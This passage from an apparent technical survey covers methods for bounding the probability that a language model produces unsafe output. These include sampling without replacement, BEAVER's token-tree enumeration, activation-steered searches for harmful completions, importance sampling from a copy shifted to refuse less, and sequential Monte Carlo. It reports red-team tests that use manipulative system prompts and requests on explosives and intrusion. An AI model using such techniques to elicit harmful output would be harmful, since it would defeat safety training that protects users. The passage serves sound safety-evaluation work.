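The root's total has to be random for this to work. Kool and colleagues note that fixing it at zero doesn't affect which responses the program samples, because the maximum is independent of the argmax. But it does affect the threshold, so with two equally likely responses and k = 1, the estimated probability of the whole set would average 0.77 instead of 1.

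The sum of p/q over all k responses, safe and unsafe, averages 1 but varies from sample to sample. In the example it is 1.35. Dividing the estimate by this sum gives a normalised estimate, here 0.18. It is biased, but the bias disappears as the sample grows to include every response. Kool and colleagues prefer the normalised estimate because its variance is lower in practice.

Shi and colleagues' sampler doesn't produce a threshold, so they draw one afterwards by simulating the arrival times. Each arrival time is the previous one plus an exponential variable divided by the probability not yet sampled. They can draw several thresholds for the same sample and average the estimates to reduce random variation.

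Estimators of this kind were originally intended for monitoring internet traffic. In *Priority sampling estimating arbitrary subset sums*, Duffield, Lund and Thorup consider a router that keeps perhaps a hundred traffic records an hour. Analysts may later want to estimate how much traffic came from a worm whose signature was unknown when the router took the sample. A tester could likewise apply a new judge to an old sample of responses and still get an unbiased estimate.

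Duffield and colleagues use slightly different random numbers, and their version has nearly the lowest possible variance when nothing is known about the subset in advance. Graduate Descent's blog post *Estimating Means in a Finite Universe* explains this result and finds that the version with exponential times performs about equally well. It adds that prior knowledge of the subset may allow a better estimator. For unsafe outputs, that would mean knowing something about where they are in the tree.

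### Estimating BLEU scores and entropy

Kool and colleagues (2019) tested the weighted estimator on English-to-French translation. For each of three sentences, they estimated the average BLEU score of the model's translations at temperatures of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. They used samples of up to 250 translations and repeated every estimate 100 times to measure how much it varied.

At the three lowest temperatures, the normalised estimate varied significantly less than the estimate from plain sampling and had no visible bias. At a temperature of 0.5, the two estimates were about equally precise. The results were similar for the entropy of the model's distribution. Entropy is a somewhat different test because it averages −ln p, which is largest for unlikely translations, while good translations tend to be likely.

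At low temperatures, a few translations have most of the probability, so plain sampling draws them repeatedly. Repeats are much less common at a temperature of 0.5, so avoiding them gains little. Kool and colleagues didn't test the estimator at 1.0, where the translations were poor and the average BLEU score was below 10, but Angell and colleagues used that temperature for their 10,000 answers per request. A chatbot's refusals may be more repetitive than translations at the same temperature, so the gain might disappear at a different temperature.

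### When every unsafe response is improbable

Whether the method helps with rare unsafe outputs depends on the size of pτ for each unsafe response. If pτ is small, then

p/q = p / (1 − e^(−pτ)) ≈ 1/τ + p/2,

and the second term is negligible. Every unsafe response in the sample then has the same weight, 1/τ, whatever its probability. The estimate is the number of unsafe responses divided by τ, which is the same as plain sampling's estimate with τ in place of n. The exact probabilities p(y | x), which plain sampling ignores, cancel out here as well.

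Suppose P(B) is 10⁻⁵, spread over a huge number of unsafe responses, and no single safe response is likely either. A sample of 1,000 distinct responses then has a τ of about 1,000 and contains 1,000 · 10⁻⁵ = 0.01 unsafe responses on average. In about 99% of runs, the sample contains none and the estimate is 0. In almost all the others, it contains one and the estimate is about 10⁻³, which is 100 times too high. The average over many runs is correct, but no single run gives a useful estimate.

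Normalising doesn't help, because if all k weights are equal, the normalised estimate is the number of unsafe responses divided by k, which is again plain sampling's formula. *Estimating Gradients for Discrete Random Variables by Sampling without Replacement* (2020) and *Conditional Poisson Stochastic Beam Search* (2021) give more elaborate estimators for samples without replacement. These can reduce the variance for quantities to which every response contributes, but no reweighting can extract an estimate of P(B) from a sample with no unsafe responses.

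The method does better if a single response accounts for nearly all of P(B). The exact probability of that response is known once it is in the sample, so the estimate's error comes almost entirely from whether the sample includes it. The relative standard error is √((1 − q)/q), which falls to 10% at τ = 4.6/P(B). Plain sampling needs n = 100/P(B) for the same error, about 22 times as much. At P(B) = 10⁻⁵, this means running the search to a time of 460,000 instead of drawing 10 million samples. Even in this case, the search has to run to a time several times 1/P(B).

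### Why the tree doesn't lead to unsafe responses sooner

The best-first search could continue until it outputs an unsafe response. That response would have the highest total in B, which is the perturbed maximum that the Gumbel estimators need. But the search outputs responses in order of arrival time, and the first unsafe one arrives at time 1/P(B) on average. The judge therefore has to check about 1/P(B) responses, unless many of the earlier ones are so likely that ordinary sampling would repeat them.

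A\* sampling can be faster than rejection sampling only if it has useful upper bounds. A response's score is the model's log-probability, which the program can sample from directly, plus the judge's term, which is 0 for an unsafe response and minus infinity for a safe one. The upper bound on the judge's term is 0 for any prefix that might lead to an unsafe response, which without further information is every prefix. With the same bound everywhere, A\* sampling takes 1/P(B) steps on average, the same as rejection sampling.

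If a tester could prove that some prefixes never lead to an unsafe response, the search could skip them. When these safe prefixes have total probability s, the average number of checks falls to (1 − s)/P(B). For P(B) = 10⁻⁶, reducing the average from a million checks to a thousand would require proving that 99.9% of the model's output, by probability, is safe.

Knowing how much unsafe probability lies below each prefix would be enough to go straight to the unsafe responses. The program could then draw totals for the unsafe leaves alone, just as it now does for all leaves. The largest unsafe total below a prefix has location

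ln [ p(prefix) · P(unsafe | prefix) ].

The model gives the first factor but not the second. At the root, the first factor is 1 and the second is P(B), the quantity being estimated, so the program would need P(B) to draw its first random number.

Guaranteed upper limits on P(unsafe | prefix) would partly substitute for its exact value. A program could use the limits to set the probability of choosing each token and restart with any probability left over, as Hazan and colleagues' sampler does for graphical models. If the limit at the root is u, and the limits below it are consistent with one another, this takes u/P(B) attempts on average for each unsafe response. Without more knowledge, the only guaranteed limit is u = 1. A neural network can learn to predict where unsafe responses are, but its predictions aren't guaranteed limits, and using them requires a different correction.

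### When most of the output is a few stock refusals

Sampling without replacement saves the most when the model keeps giving the same safe answers. Running the search to a time of τ gives about as much information about a widely spread unsafe set as τ plain samples. Its cost is the number of distinct responses that arrive by then, which averages

K(τ) = Σ (1 − e^(−p(y)τ)), summed over all responses y.

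This is never more than τ, and it is much less if a few responses have most of the probability.

Suppose 100 stock refusals have a probability of 0.9% each, or 90% in total, and the other 10% is spread over a vast number of responses. With τ = 10,000, each stock refusal has pτ = 90 and is practically certain to arrive. The other responses contribute about 0.1 · 10,000 = 1,000 distinct responses. The search therefore generates about 1,100 responses, roughly a ninth of the 10,000 that plain sampling would draw. About 9,000 of those 10,000 draws would be stock refusals.

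The saving can't grow much beyond this. For a large τ, nearly all the new responses come from the other 10% of the probability, so the factor approaches 10. A factor of 100 would require stock answers with 99% of the probability. P(B) still determines how large τ has to be.

Kool and colleagues describe how to get the same saving with ordinary samples. For each sample, the program either repeats a response it has already found, with that response's own probability, or draws a new one. Repeats take almost no computation, so a tester who already has code for plain sampling could keep the usual estimate and confidence interval while generating only the distinct responses, about 1,100 of them.

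Shi and colleagues counted repeats among the samples from a neural network that proposes short round trips through a set of cities. Out of 1,280 sampled routes, about 1,274 were repeats with 20 cities, but only 219 with 100 cities. Longer outputs leave more room for variation, and chatbot answers are usually much longer than 100 tokens.

*LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measures this variation with a branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. A branching factor of b over L tokens corresponds to about b^L typical responses. For 100 tokens, a factor of 1.05 gives about 130 responses, close to the example of stock refusals. But a factor of 1.2 gives about 80 million, so a sample of 10,000 would contain almost no repeats.

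Safety training makes responses less varied. The thesis *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) finds that alignment tuning, which turns a raw language model into an assistant, concentrates probability sharply in the early part of a response. Many refusals therefore probably share an opening. If they differ later on, the program still has to generate and judge each of them, and it saves only the work on the shared opening.

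That saving is often modest. Li, Zenn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees*, report that when models write code, up to about 20% of the tokens generated by plain sampling repeat a prefix from another sample, which is the most that reusing prefixes could save. The models in that experiment sampled only from tokens above a probability threshold, which makes repeats more likely. Such a threshold could also remove the unlikely first token of an unsafe answer, so it isn't suitable for estimating P(B) when sampling from the full distribution.

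### The upper limit after an empty search

If the search finds no unsafe response by time τ, the result still gives an upper limit on P(B). In the exponential race, the chance that nothing unsafe arrives by time τ is e^(−P(B)τ). Setting this equal to 5% gives

P(B) = ln 20 / τ ≈ 3/τ.

With 95% confidence, P(B) is therefore below 3/τ. This is the rule of 3 with time in place of the number of samples. In the example with stock refusals, 1,100 distinct safe responses support a limit of 3 in 10,000, the same as 10,000 ordinary samples with no unsafe output. A limit of one in a million requires τ = 3 million, which takes about 300,000 distinct responses instead of three million ordinary samples.

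The limit doesn't depend on how the unsafe probability is divided among responses, and holds even if the tester decides when to stop while the search is running. It can be wrong only if τ exceeds 3/P(B) and no unsafe response has arrived by then. The chance that none arrives before 3/P(B) is 5%, whatever the stopping rule.

If the sample does contain unsafe responses, the tester needs a full confidence interval. *Sketch-Based Estimation of Subpopulation-Weight* (Cohen and Kaplan, 2008) gives confidence bounds for the total weight of a subset in samples of this kind.

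The search also gives an upper limit on P(B) that doesn't depend on chance. Responses the judge has cleared don't count toward P(B), so P(B) is at most the total probability of the responses the search hasn't output. After the 1,100 responses in the example, this limit is still nearly 10%.

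## Upper and lower bounds from enumerating the token tree

In the example with stock refusals, adding up the exact probabilities of the responses that the judge had cleared gave an upper limit on P(B) of nearly 10%. A tester can also add up the probabilities of the unsafe responses that a search finds, which gives a lower limit:

total probability of unsafe responses found ≤ P(B) ≤ 1 − total probability of safe responses found.

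In the two-level example, suppose a search has found "I can't", with probability 0.72, and the short unsafe answer, with probability 0.08. P(B) must then lie between 0.08 and 0.28. The gap of 0.20 is the total probability of the two responses the search hasn't found.

These bounds are sound, meaning they hold with certainty and not just at some confidence level. A poor search widens the gap between the upper and lower bounds but can't put the true value outside them, whereas the Gumbel upper bounds can fail if the solver misses a maximum. The difficulty is covering enough of the model's output to make the gap small.

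### Extending the most likely prefix first

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) describes a program of the same name that computes both bounds. The program stores the explored part of the token tree and a list of unresolved leaves, which are unfinished prefixes and complete responses that the judge hasn't labeled yet. At each step it takes the most likely unresolved leaf. If the leaf is a complete response, the judge labels it. Otherwise, the program runs the model once and adds a leaf for every possible next token. The search stops when every unresolved leaf has a probability of at most ε, a tolerance the tester chooses, or when the budget of model runs is used up.

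Wadhwa and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model that answers a question about listing files by writing a command. The judge flags any answer that contains one of three risky strings, such as the command for deleting files. With a tolerance of 0.08, the search stops after eight model runs, having found three safe answers with a total probability of 0.58 and one unsafe answer with a probability of 0.09. The remaining 0.33 belongs to leaves that are each below the tolerance, so P(B) lies between 0.09 and 0.42.

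Here, an answer that contains a risky string stays unsafe whatever comes next. As soon as the judge flags a prefix, the program can therefore add the prefix's whole probability to the lower bound without exploring its continuations. In the toy example, this raises the lower bound from 0.09 to 0.17 and saves three model runs.

Wadhwa and colleagues prove that extending the most likely leaf first reaches a given tolerance ε in the fewest possible model runs, as long as each run extends one prefix. The proof uses the fact that adding a token can't make a text more likely. Any search has to extend every prefix with a probability above ε, because otherwise some unresolved leaf would still be above ε. Taking the most likely leaf first extends only these prefixes. Fewer than 1/ε prefixes of each length can have a probability above ε, so with ε = 0.001 and responses of up to 32 tokens, the search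 takes fewer than 32,000 model runs.

However, the theorem is about the tolerance, and a small tolerance doesn't guarantee a small gap. A thousand unresolved leaves with probability 0.0003 each are all below a tolerance of 0.001, but together they leave a gap of 0.3. The theorem also doesn't account for the judge. If the unsafe responses are rare, the optimal order uses nearly all its model runs on safe ones.

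### Tests on toxicity, insecure code and private data

Wadhwa and colleagues tested BEAVER on five open-weight models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters. They used three tasks with 300 prompts each, and every prompt combined a request with a system prompt designed to make the model misbehave.

- **Toxicity:** the model continues a provocative sentence, and a classifier called Detoxify scores the result. A response counts as toxic if it or any prefix of it scores at least 0.5.
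- **Insecure code:** the model continues a piece of C or C++ code, and a set of fixed rules looks for known security flaws.
- **Privacy:** the model completes a list of email addresses, and the judge checks for real addresses from a public collection of company emails.

The toxicity and code tasks limit responses to 32 tokens and use a tolerance of 0.001 and a budget of 2,500 model runs per prompt. The privacy task limits responses to 16 tokens.

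For comparison, Wadhwa and colleagues computed the same kind of bounds from plain sampling by adding up the probabilities of the distinct responses they drew. The table shows the resulting bounds on the probability of a toxic response, averaged over the 300 prompts.

| Model | BEAVER | Plain sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 9% to 32% | 0.3% to 35% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 21% to 43% | 0.4% to 45% |
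| Qwen2.5-14B | 61% to 99.6% | 2.3% to 99.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 68% to 97% | 4.6% to 98% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76% to 98% | 2.8% to 99% |

BEAVER's lower bounds are far higher than the sampling method's, but its upper bounds are only slightly better. This is probably because BEAVER counts every possible continuation of a toxic prefix at once, while the sampling method counts only the complete response it drew. The upper bound has no similar shortcut because a harmless prefix can still turn toxic, so both methods have to find complete safe responses one at a time.

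Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt risky if the probability of an unsafe response is above 10%. On toxicity, BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky as the sampling method did, with 4.4 times fewer model runs. On insecure code, it proved 1.2 times as many risky, with 1.5 times fewer runs. In the privacy task, where the judge looked only at complete responses, the two methods' counts of risky prompts differed by at most one for every model. The sampling method still needed about 13 times as many model runs, because it kept drawing the same few addresses. Sampling without replacement would avoid much of that repetition.

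The search is fast enough for routine use on short responses. It took about two minutes per prompt for toxicity and code, and with 32 prompts running at once, a whole task took less than 25 minutes. But even with a threshold as high as 10%, BEAVER could not classify 120 to 161 of the 300 prompts on insecure code, depending on the model.

The gap narrows slowly as the tolerance decreases. Wadhwa and colleagues ran Qwen3-4B with a much larger budget and recorded the average gap at three tolerances.

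| Tolerance | Code: model runs | Code: gap | Toxicity: model runs | Toxicity: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 219 | 0.393 | 82 | 0.268 |
| 0.001 | 1,161 | 0.247 | 561 | 0.224 |
| 0.0001 | 6,126 | 0.153 | 4,068 | 0.178 |

Each tenfold cut in the tolerance takes five to seven times as many model runs. On toxicity, 50 times as many runs reduced the gap by only a third.

### A certificate for a distribution of prompts

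The bounds for one prompt don't apply to another, but a tester can draw prompts at random from a larger collection and count how many BEAVER proves risky. Wadhwa and colleagues built collections of 4,096 to 10,000 prompts by combining each request with 100 to 200 variants of a manipulative system prompt. They drew 300 prompts per task and computed a Clopper-Pearson interval for the share of the collection that BEAVER would prove risky.

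For Qwen3-4B on toxicity, 54 of the 300 prompts were risky, which gives a 95% interval of 13.8% to 22.8%. For Llama-3.3-70B, 279 were risky, with an interval of 89.5% to 95.6%. For every model, at least 42% of the collection is risky in the privacy task and at least 27% in the code task.

The lower end of this interval is also a valid lower limit on the share of prompts that are truly risky, because BEAVER never wrongly labels a prompt risky, but the upper end isn't a valid upper limit, because some undecided prompts may be risky too. Qwen3-4B had 104 undecided prompts on toxicity. Counting them all as risky gives 158 risky prompts out of 300 and an upper limit of about 58%, so the true share could be anywhere from 14% to 58%.

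The certificate combines a statistical guarantee about the prompts with a guarantee that holds with certainty about the responses to each prompt. But it provides little information about rare outputs, because a model with a 5% chance of answering each prompt unsafely would have no risky prompts under this definition.

### Steering the search towards unsafe responses

Nazeri and colleagues give up the upper bound and search only for unsafe responses. They first collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses to the prompt from an unrestricted model. They feed these to the model under test and record its activations, the numbers each layer computes while processing text. Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives a direction that roughly represents harmfulness.

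The search scores each prefix by multiplying its probability by a measure of how closely its activations match this direction, then adding a bonus for short prefixes. It repeatedly extends the prefix with the highest score, using only the K most likely next tokens. As in BEAVER, when the judge flags a prefix, the search adds the prefix's whole probability to the lower bound. This search uses half of the budget. The other half is used to extend the most promising prefixes by repeatedly adding the most likely next token, until the judge flags the text or it reaches 128 tokens.

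If the direction is wrong, the search finds fewer unsafe responses and the lower bound is smaller but still sound. A tester can therefore use any heuristic, even one with no theoretical justification.

Nazeri and colleagues tested four requests with a budget of 1,000 tokens each. The table shows their lower bounds at a temperature of 1.0, together with the upper Clopper-Pearson limit from plain sampling with the same budget and K = 10. Plain sampling found no unsafe responses, so its lower limit was zero every time.

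| Request | Model | Lower bound, K = 10 | Lower bound, K = 20 | Upper limit from sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosives, with a claim of authorisation | Phi-4 | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 3.1 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.264 |
| Explosives | Llama-3.2-3B | 4.25 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.08 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.052 |
| Network intrusion | Llama-3.2-3B | 7.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.092 |
| Robbery | Llama-3.2-3B | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.102 |

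The search established a lower bound of 4.25 × 10⁻⁷ with the computation needed to sample only about 70 ordinary responses. If the true probability were equal to that bound, plain sampling would need more than two million responses, on average, to produce one unsafe response. The search also produces unsafe responses that developers can use for further training.

However, the result is a very imprecise estimate of P(B). The lower bound and the sampling limit for this request differ by a factor of about 120,000, and for Phi-4 they differ by 13 orders of magnitude. The lower bound also depends heavily on the search settings. For the network request, raising K from 10 to 20 made it 54 times larger, although P(B) for the full model did not change. A tester therefore can't use these bounds to rank models or prompts, because a higher bound may only mean that the search went better.

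Wadhwa and colleagues compared the two methods on 50 prompts from each of two tasks, using their own implementation of the search by Nazeri and colleagues. With similar budgets, BEAVER proved more prompts risky in every comparison, for example 47 against 20 for Gemma-3-12B on toxicity. But these prompts often produced unsafe responses, which favours a search that starts with the most likely text. At a tolerance of 0.001, BEAVER never extends a prefix with probability below 0.001, so it would usually miss unsafe responses as rare as those in the table above. A search guided towards unsafe text should do better at finding them.

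### Which distribution the bounds apply to

A search limited to the K most likely tokens can use their original probabilities, and its lower bound then applies to the full model. It can also renormalise the probabilities so that they add up to 1. For example, if the top 10 tokens at some position have a total probability of 0.95, the search divides each of their probabilities by 0.95. The bound then applies to a decoder that only picks from the top 10 tokens.

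Renormalising raises the probability of every response that the search can reach. If the top tokens have 95% of the probability at every position, renormalising multiplies the probability of a 20-token response by 2.8 and that of a 100-token response by about 170. A lower bound on the restricted decoder's P(B) could therefore be higher than the full model's true P(B).

BEAVER handles this correctly for the full model. It discards unlikely tokens to save memory, but keeps the original probabilities and treats the discarded probability as unresolved. Nazeri and colleagues define P(B) with the full distribution but don't state whether their search renormalises. Their algorithm gets the next-token distribution for a given temperature and K, then extends the prefix with every token of positive probability. This suggests that the distribution was already cut to K tokens, and standard software renormalises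 when it makes that cut. If their search does renormalise, their numbers are lower bounds for a decoder limited to the top 10 or 20 tokens. Recomputing the probability of each unsafe text with the full model would resolve this and take only one more model run per text.

### Why memorised text is easier

A short search can give a lower bound close to the true value when the target is text the model has memorised. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) give a model 50 tokens from a book and estimate how likely it is to continue with the next 50, allowing up to five edits (tokens inserted, deleted or replaced). This is mathematically the same as estimating P(B), with near-copies of the passage in place of unsafe responses and a count of edits in place of the judge.

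Cooper and colleagues use beam search that keeps 20 prefixes at each step and extends each with its 40 most likely next tokens. They don't cut the list back to 20 after the last step, so the search returns up to 800 continuations. Adding up the probabilities of the near-copies among these gives a lower bound on the probability of generating a near-copy. Cooper and colleagues state that they renormalise over the top 40 tokens, so the bound applies to top-40 decoding.

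For one passage of *The Great Gatsby* and the model Llama 2 7B, the lower bound on the probability of a near-copy was about 0.01, or 89.4% of an estimate from 10,000 samples per run. The search processed about as many tokens as drawing 20 samples would, and those samples would probably have contained no near-copy. This is a single example, and most passages have no large sample to compare with.

The method works because memorised text is likely at every step. A 50-token continuation with a probability of at least 0.001 has a geometric mean probability of at least 0.87 per token, and at most nine of its tokens can have a probability of 0.5 or less. Cooper and colleagues also prove that a beam of 20 never drops a prefix with a probability above 1/21, or about 4.8%. Dropping one would require 20 other prefixes at least as likely, and the 21 probabilities would then add up to more than 1.

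An unsafe answer from a well-trained model usually starts with an unlikely token, so it has no such protection. In the example with 100 stock refusals, a beam of 20 could fill up with refusals long before it reached an opening with a probability of one in a million.

For memorised text, the search can also check after each token whether any continuation could still end up within five edits of the passage, and drop the prefix if none could. This leaves more room for promising prefixes and often stops the search early. Nobody has such a test for unsafe responses. Even for memorised text, Cooper and colleagues say their method's upper bounds are often loose, and they use only the lower bounds.

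### How many responses share the probability

Both bounds depend on how many responses it takes to cover most of the probability, and the branching factor indicates this number. *LLM Probability Concentration* computes the branching factor as e^h, where h is the average entropy per token in nats, so there are effectively e^(hL) responses of L tokens.

The entropy also indicates how likely an individual response is. A theorem in the same paper shows that, for long responses, the average −ln p per token is nearly always close to the average entropy of the next-token distributions along that response. At 0.5 nats per token, a typical 32-token response therefore has a probability of about e^(−16), or one in nine million. The table shows the effective number of responses for three branching factors.

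| Branching factor | Nats per token | 10 tokens | 32 tokens | 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 0.05 | 2 | 5 | 17,000 |
| 1.2 | 0.18 | 6 | 340 | 7 × 10¹⁵ |
| 1.65 | 0.5 | 150 | 9 million | e¹⁰⁰, or 3 × 10⁴³ |

*LLM Probability Concentration* suggests that alignment tuning typically makes the branching factor two to five times smaller, and can reduce it from 12 to 1.2 at the start of a response. The branching factor also tends to fall as a response gets longer, so extrapolating an early value to the full length overestimates the number of responses. However, these measurements excluded the least likely tokens at each position, which together held up to 10% of the probability. The full distribution has more variety, and unsafe responses may well begin with one of the excluded tokens.

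Wadhwa and colleagues tested BEAVER on reasoning models, which write a chain of reasoning before they answer. The chains are far too long to enumerate, so the researchers sampled 50 for each of 10 prompts and computed bounds only for the answer that follows each chain. With Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking on toxicity, 301 chains ended in a decision to refuse. BEAVER could prove for only one of these that the answer was at least 90% likely to be harmless, but only nine of the others were provably risky. The bounds were loose because a refusal can be worded in so many ways that most wordings fell below the tolerance, even though the answers had at most 32 tokens.

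Less random decoding closes much of the gap between the upper and lower bounds. For Qwen3-4B, Wadhwa and colleagues lowered the temperature to 0.7 and kept at most 20 tokens at each position, which together held about 80% of the probability. The average gap on toxicity fell from 0.224 to 0.036, with about half as many model runs. Greedy decoding allows only one response, so the gap is zero after about 17 runs. These bounds are exact for the decoder used, but they don't cover responses that it rules out.

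By the same calculation, a lower bound can be good if the judge can flag an unsafe answer early. Suppose an unsafe opening has a probability of one in a million and the rest of the answer has an entropy of 0.5 nats per token. If the judge needs to see all 200 tokens, a typical unsafe response has a probability of about 10⁻⁶ · e^(−100), or 4 × 10⁻⁵⁰, and finding a billion of them would give a lower bound of only about 4 × 10⁻⁴¹. If the judge can flag the answer 10 tokens after the opening, there are only about 150 typical continuations to find, and a short search could recover most of P(B). Nazeri and colleagues used a short list of forbidden words as the judge for three of their four requests, which is probably one reason 1,000 tokens were enough.

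### What an upper limit of one in a million would take

To prove that P(B) is at most one in a million, a search has to find safe responses with a total probability of at least 0.999999. The typical responses alone don't reach that total, because the unlikely ones have a combined probability far above one in a million.

Suppose a model chooses between two tokens at every position, one with a probability of 80% and the other with 20%, which gives an entropy of 0.5 nats per token. There are 2³², or 4.3 billion, possible responses of 32 tokens. The most likely million cover about half of the probability, and the most likely 40 million cover about 90%. To show that the probability of an unsafe response is at most one in a million, the judge would have to clear about 3.6 billion responses, or 83% of them. A real model chooses from about 100,000 tokens at each position, most of them very unlikely,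 so its tail of unlikely responses is much longer.

BEAVER's measured gaps lead to a similar conclusion. On insecure code, cutting the tolerance from 0.001 to 0.0001 made the gap 1.6 times smaller and took 5.3 times as many model runs. If these ratios stayed the same, reaching a gap of one in a million would take another 25 tenfold cuts in the tolerance and about 10²² model runs per prompt. This is only a rough estimate, because the ratios will probably change. By comparison, the three million plain samples needed for a limit of one in a million at 95% confidence take about 100 million model runs at 32 tokens each.

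The search would also have to keep every token. BEAVER's standard settings discard tokens outside the top 99% of probability at each position, and any beyond the 500 most likely. The discarded probability averaged 1.8% on toxicity and 2.4% on insecure code. This probability counts as unresolved, so with these settings the average upper bound can't fall below about 2%, even if every response the search finds is safe.

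The only way to avoid listing nearly all the safe responses is to prove that whole groups of responses sharing a prefix, such as "I can't help with that", are almost never unsafe. This is hard to prove because some of the unsafe responses that Nazeri and colleagues found begin by warning that the request is illegal and then answer it anyway.

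## Importance sampling and sequential Monte Carlo as estimates of the same sum

A search of the token tree counts only the unsafe responses it finds, so its lower bound is far too small when the unsafe probability is spread over a vast number of responses. Importance sampling estimates the restricted partition function from a random sample, in which each response also represents many that were not drawn. It draws responses from a proposal, a different distribution in which unsafe responses are common, and weights each one by its probability under the model being tested divided by its probability under the proposal.

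### Reweighting samples from a proposal

Write q(y) for the proposal's probability of a response. Multiplying and dividing each term of the sum by q(y) gives

P(B) = Σ p(y) = Σ q(y) · [p(y)/q(y)], with both sums over all y in B.

The right-hand side is an average over responses from the proposal, with each unsafe response counted as its weight, w(y) = p(y)/q(y), and each safe one as zero. To estimate it from n sampled responses, we add the weights of the unsafe ones and divide by n. This estimate is unbiased if the proposal can produce every unsafe response that the model can.

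In the earlier example, a refusal has probability 0.90, a short unsafe answer 0.08 and a long one 0.02. Suppose a proposal gives the refusal 0.2 and each unsafe answer 0.4. Dividing the model's probability by the proposal's gives a weight of 0.2 for the short answer and 0.05 for the long one. A refusal counts as zero, so the average under the proposal is 0.4 · 0.2 + 0.4 · 0.05 = 0.10, which is P(B). A relative standard error of 10% takes 70 samples from this proposal, compared with 900 from the model itself.

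The ideal proposal is q\*(y) = p(y)/P(B) for unsafe responses and zero for safe ones. Every weight then equals P(B), so a single sample gives the exact answer. But evaluating q\* requires already knowing P(B), because P(B) is its normaliser, the number that makes its probabilities add up to 1.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, derive a formula for the cost of using any other proposal. If r is the probability that the proposal produces an unsafe response, then

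squared relative error = (1/n) · [(1 − r)/r + D/r].

D is the chi-square divergence, which measures how much the proposal distorts the relative probabilities of the unsafe responses. In the example, r is 0.8 and D is 0.36, so the bracket is 0.25 + 0.45 = 0.70. A proposal that produces almost only unsafe responses can still be poor if D is large.

Long responses make this harder because the weight is a product of one ratio per token. If the logarithm of each ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1 nats, the log weight of a 200-token response has a standard deviation of 1.4 nats, and the uneven weights multiply the number of samples needed by about e², or 7. With 0.2 nats per token, the factor is about e⁸, or 3,000.

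### A proposal made from an altered model

Angell and colleagues use an altered copy of the model as the proposal, with its internal activations shifted so that it refuses less often. They keep the copy close to the original by mixing the two models' next-token probabilities and by letting the original write everything after the opening. The ratio is 1 for every token the original writes, so only the opening affects the weight. If the opening had 20 tokens, the factor of 3,000 above would fall to about 2. They tune these settings on a tenth of their requests and then use them for all the requests.

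For most of the StrongREJECT requests in the comparison, 1,000 samples from the proposal gave estimates close to those from 10,000 ordinary samples. Angell and colleagues report that importance sampling needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples can estimate a probability of about 10⁻⁴. They also tested leading questions designed to elicit flattery or made-up facts. On these questions, importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, with a larger advantage for rarer behaviour.

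However, 10,000 ordinary samples are a weak reference for probabilities this low. At a probability of 10⁻⁴, they contain one harmful response on average, and a single hit gives a 95% interval from 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.6 × 10⁻⁴. The comparison also leaves out every request with no hits. A request with a P(B) of 10⁻⁵ has about a 10% chance of being included, and if it is, its reference value is at least ten times the true one.

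Nobody has checked the smaller estimates. The estimate for one request to Phi-4 is 5.0 × 10⁻¹². If that is right, plain sampling would need about 200 billion responses per hit. The estimate for the same request to Qwen2.5-7B is 0.0. A language model gives some probability to every possible text, so this zero probably comes from a shortcoming of the proposal.

### Twist functions and particles

Importance sampling weights a response only once it is complete. Sequential Monte Carlo instead keeps K unfinished responses, called particles, and regularly copies the promising ones and drops others. To decide which are promising, Zhao and colleagues train a twist function, ψ, that predicts the average score of the model's completions of a prefix. With a yes-or-no judge, the ideal twist is P(unsafe | prefix), which a Gumbel search would also need to go straight to the unsafe responses.

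At each position, the program adds a token to every particle and computes the weight

w = [p(token)/q(token)] · [ψ(new prefix)/ψ(old prefix)].

It then draws K particles with replacement, with probability proportional to their weights. At the last position, the judge's verdict replaces the new twist. The estimate of P(B) is the product of the average weights at all positions.

In the two-level example, a response starts with "I" with probability 0.9 and is then safe, or with "Sure" with probability 0.1 and is then unsafe. Suppose the twist is 1 for the empty prefix, 0.1 for "I" and 1 for "Sure". If we draw ten particles from the model, typically nine start with "I" and one starts with "Sure", so their average weight is 0.19. After resampling, about 53% start with "Sure". These get a final weight of 1 and the others get 0, so the estimate is 0.19 · 0.53 = 0.10. The twist for "I" should have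 been 0, but this error doesn't bias the estimate because the program divides by the same twist at the next step.

There is still a 35% chance that none of the ten particles starts with "Sure", in which case the estimate is zero. Zhao and colleagues show that the weights at each step vary least if the program draws tokens in proportion to p(token) · ψ(new prefix). In the example, this picks "Sure" 53% of the time, and the chance that all ten particles miss it falls below 0.1%.

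Zhao and colleagues train the twist by raising its value on prefixes of unsafe responses and lowering it on prefixes that the current twist already favours. This training requires examples of unsafe responses. If plain sampling can't produce them, the program has to use approximate samples from its own particles, and these may all be of one kind.

### Bounds from both directions

The same runs give bounds on ln P(B). The average of the logarithm of an unbiased estimate can't exceed the logarithm of its average, so averaging the log estimates gives a lower bound. With a yes-or-no judge, this bound is often useless, because a single run without an unsafe response has an estimate of zero, which makes the average of the logs minus infinity.

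For the upper bound, responses have to come from the ideal proposal. For these, p(y) = P(B) · q\*(y), so

average of ln [p(y)/q(y)] = ln P(B) + average of ln [q\*(y)/q(y)].

The last term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between q\* and q, which is never negative, so the left-hand side is an upper bound. Zhao and colleagues extend this to K particles by including one exact unsafe response among them and keeping at least one copy of it at every resampling step.

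An exact response is drawn from the model's own unsafe responses, each with probability p(y)/P(B). A response from an altered model doesn't qualify, because it is probably of a kind that the alteration made more likely. Plain sampling can produce an exact response, but it takes 1/P(B) samples on average, and by then the rule of 3 has already given an upper limit on P(B).

### Reaching a rare event in stages

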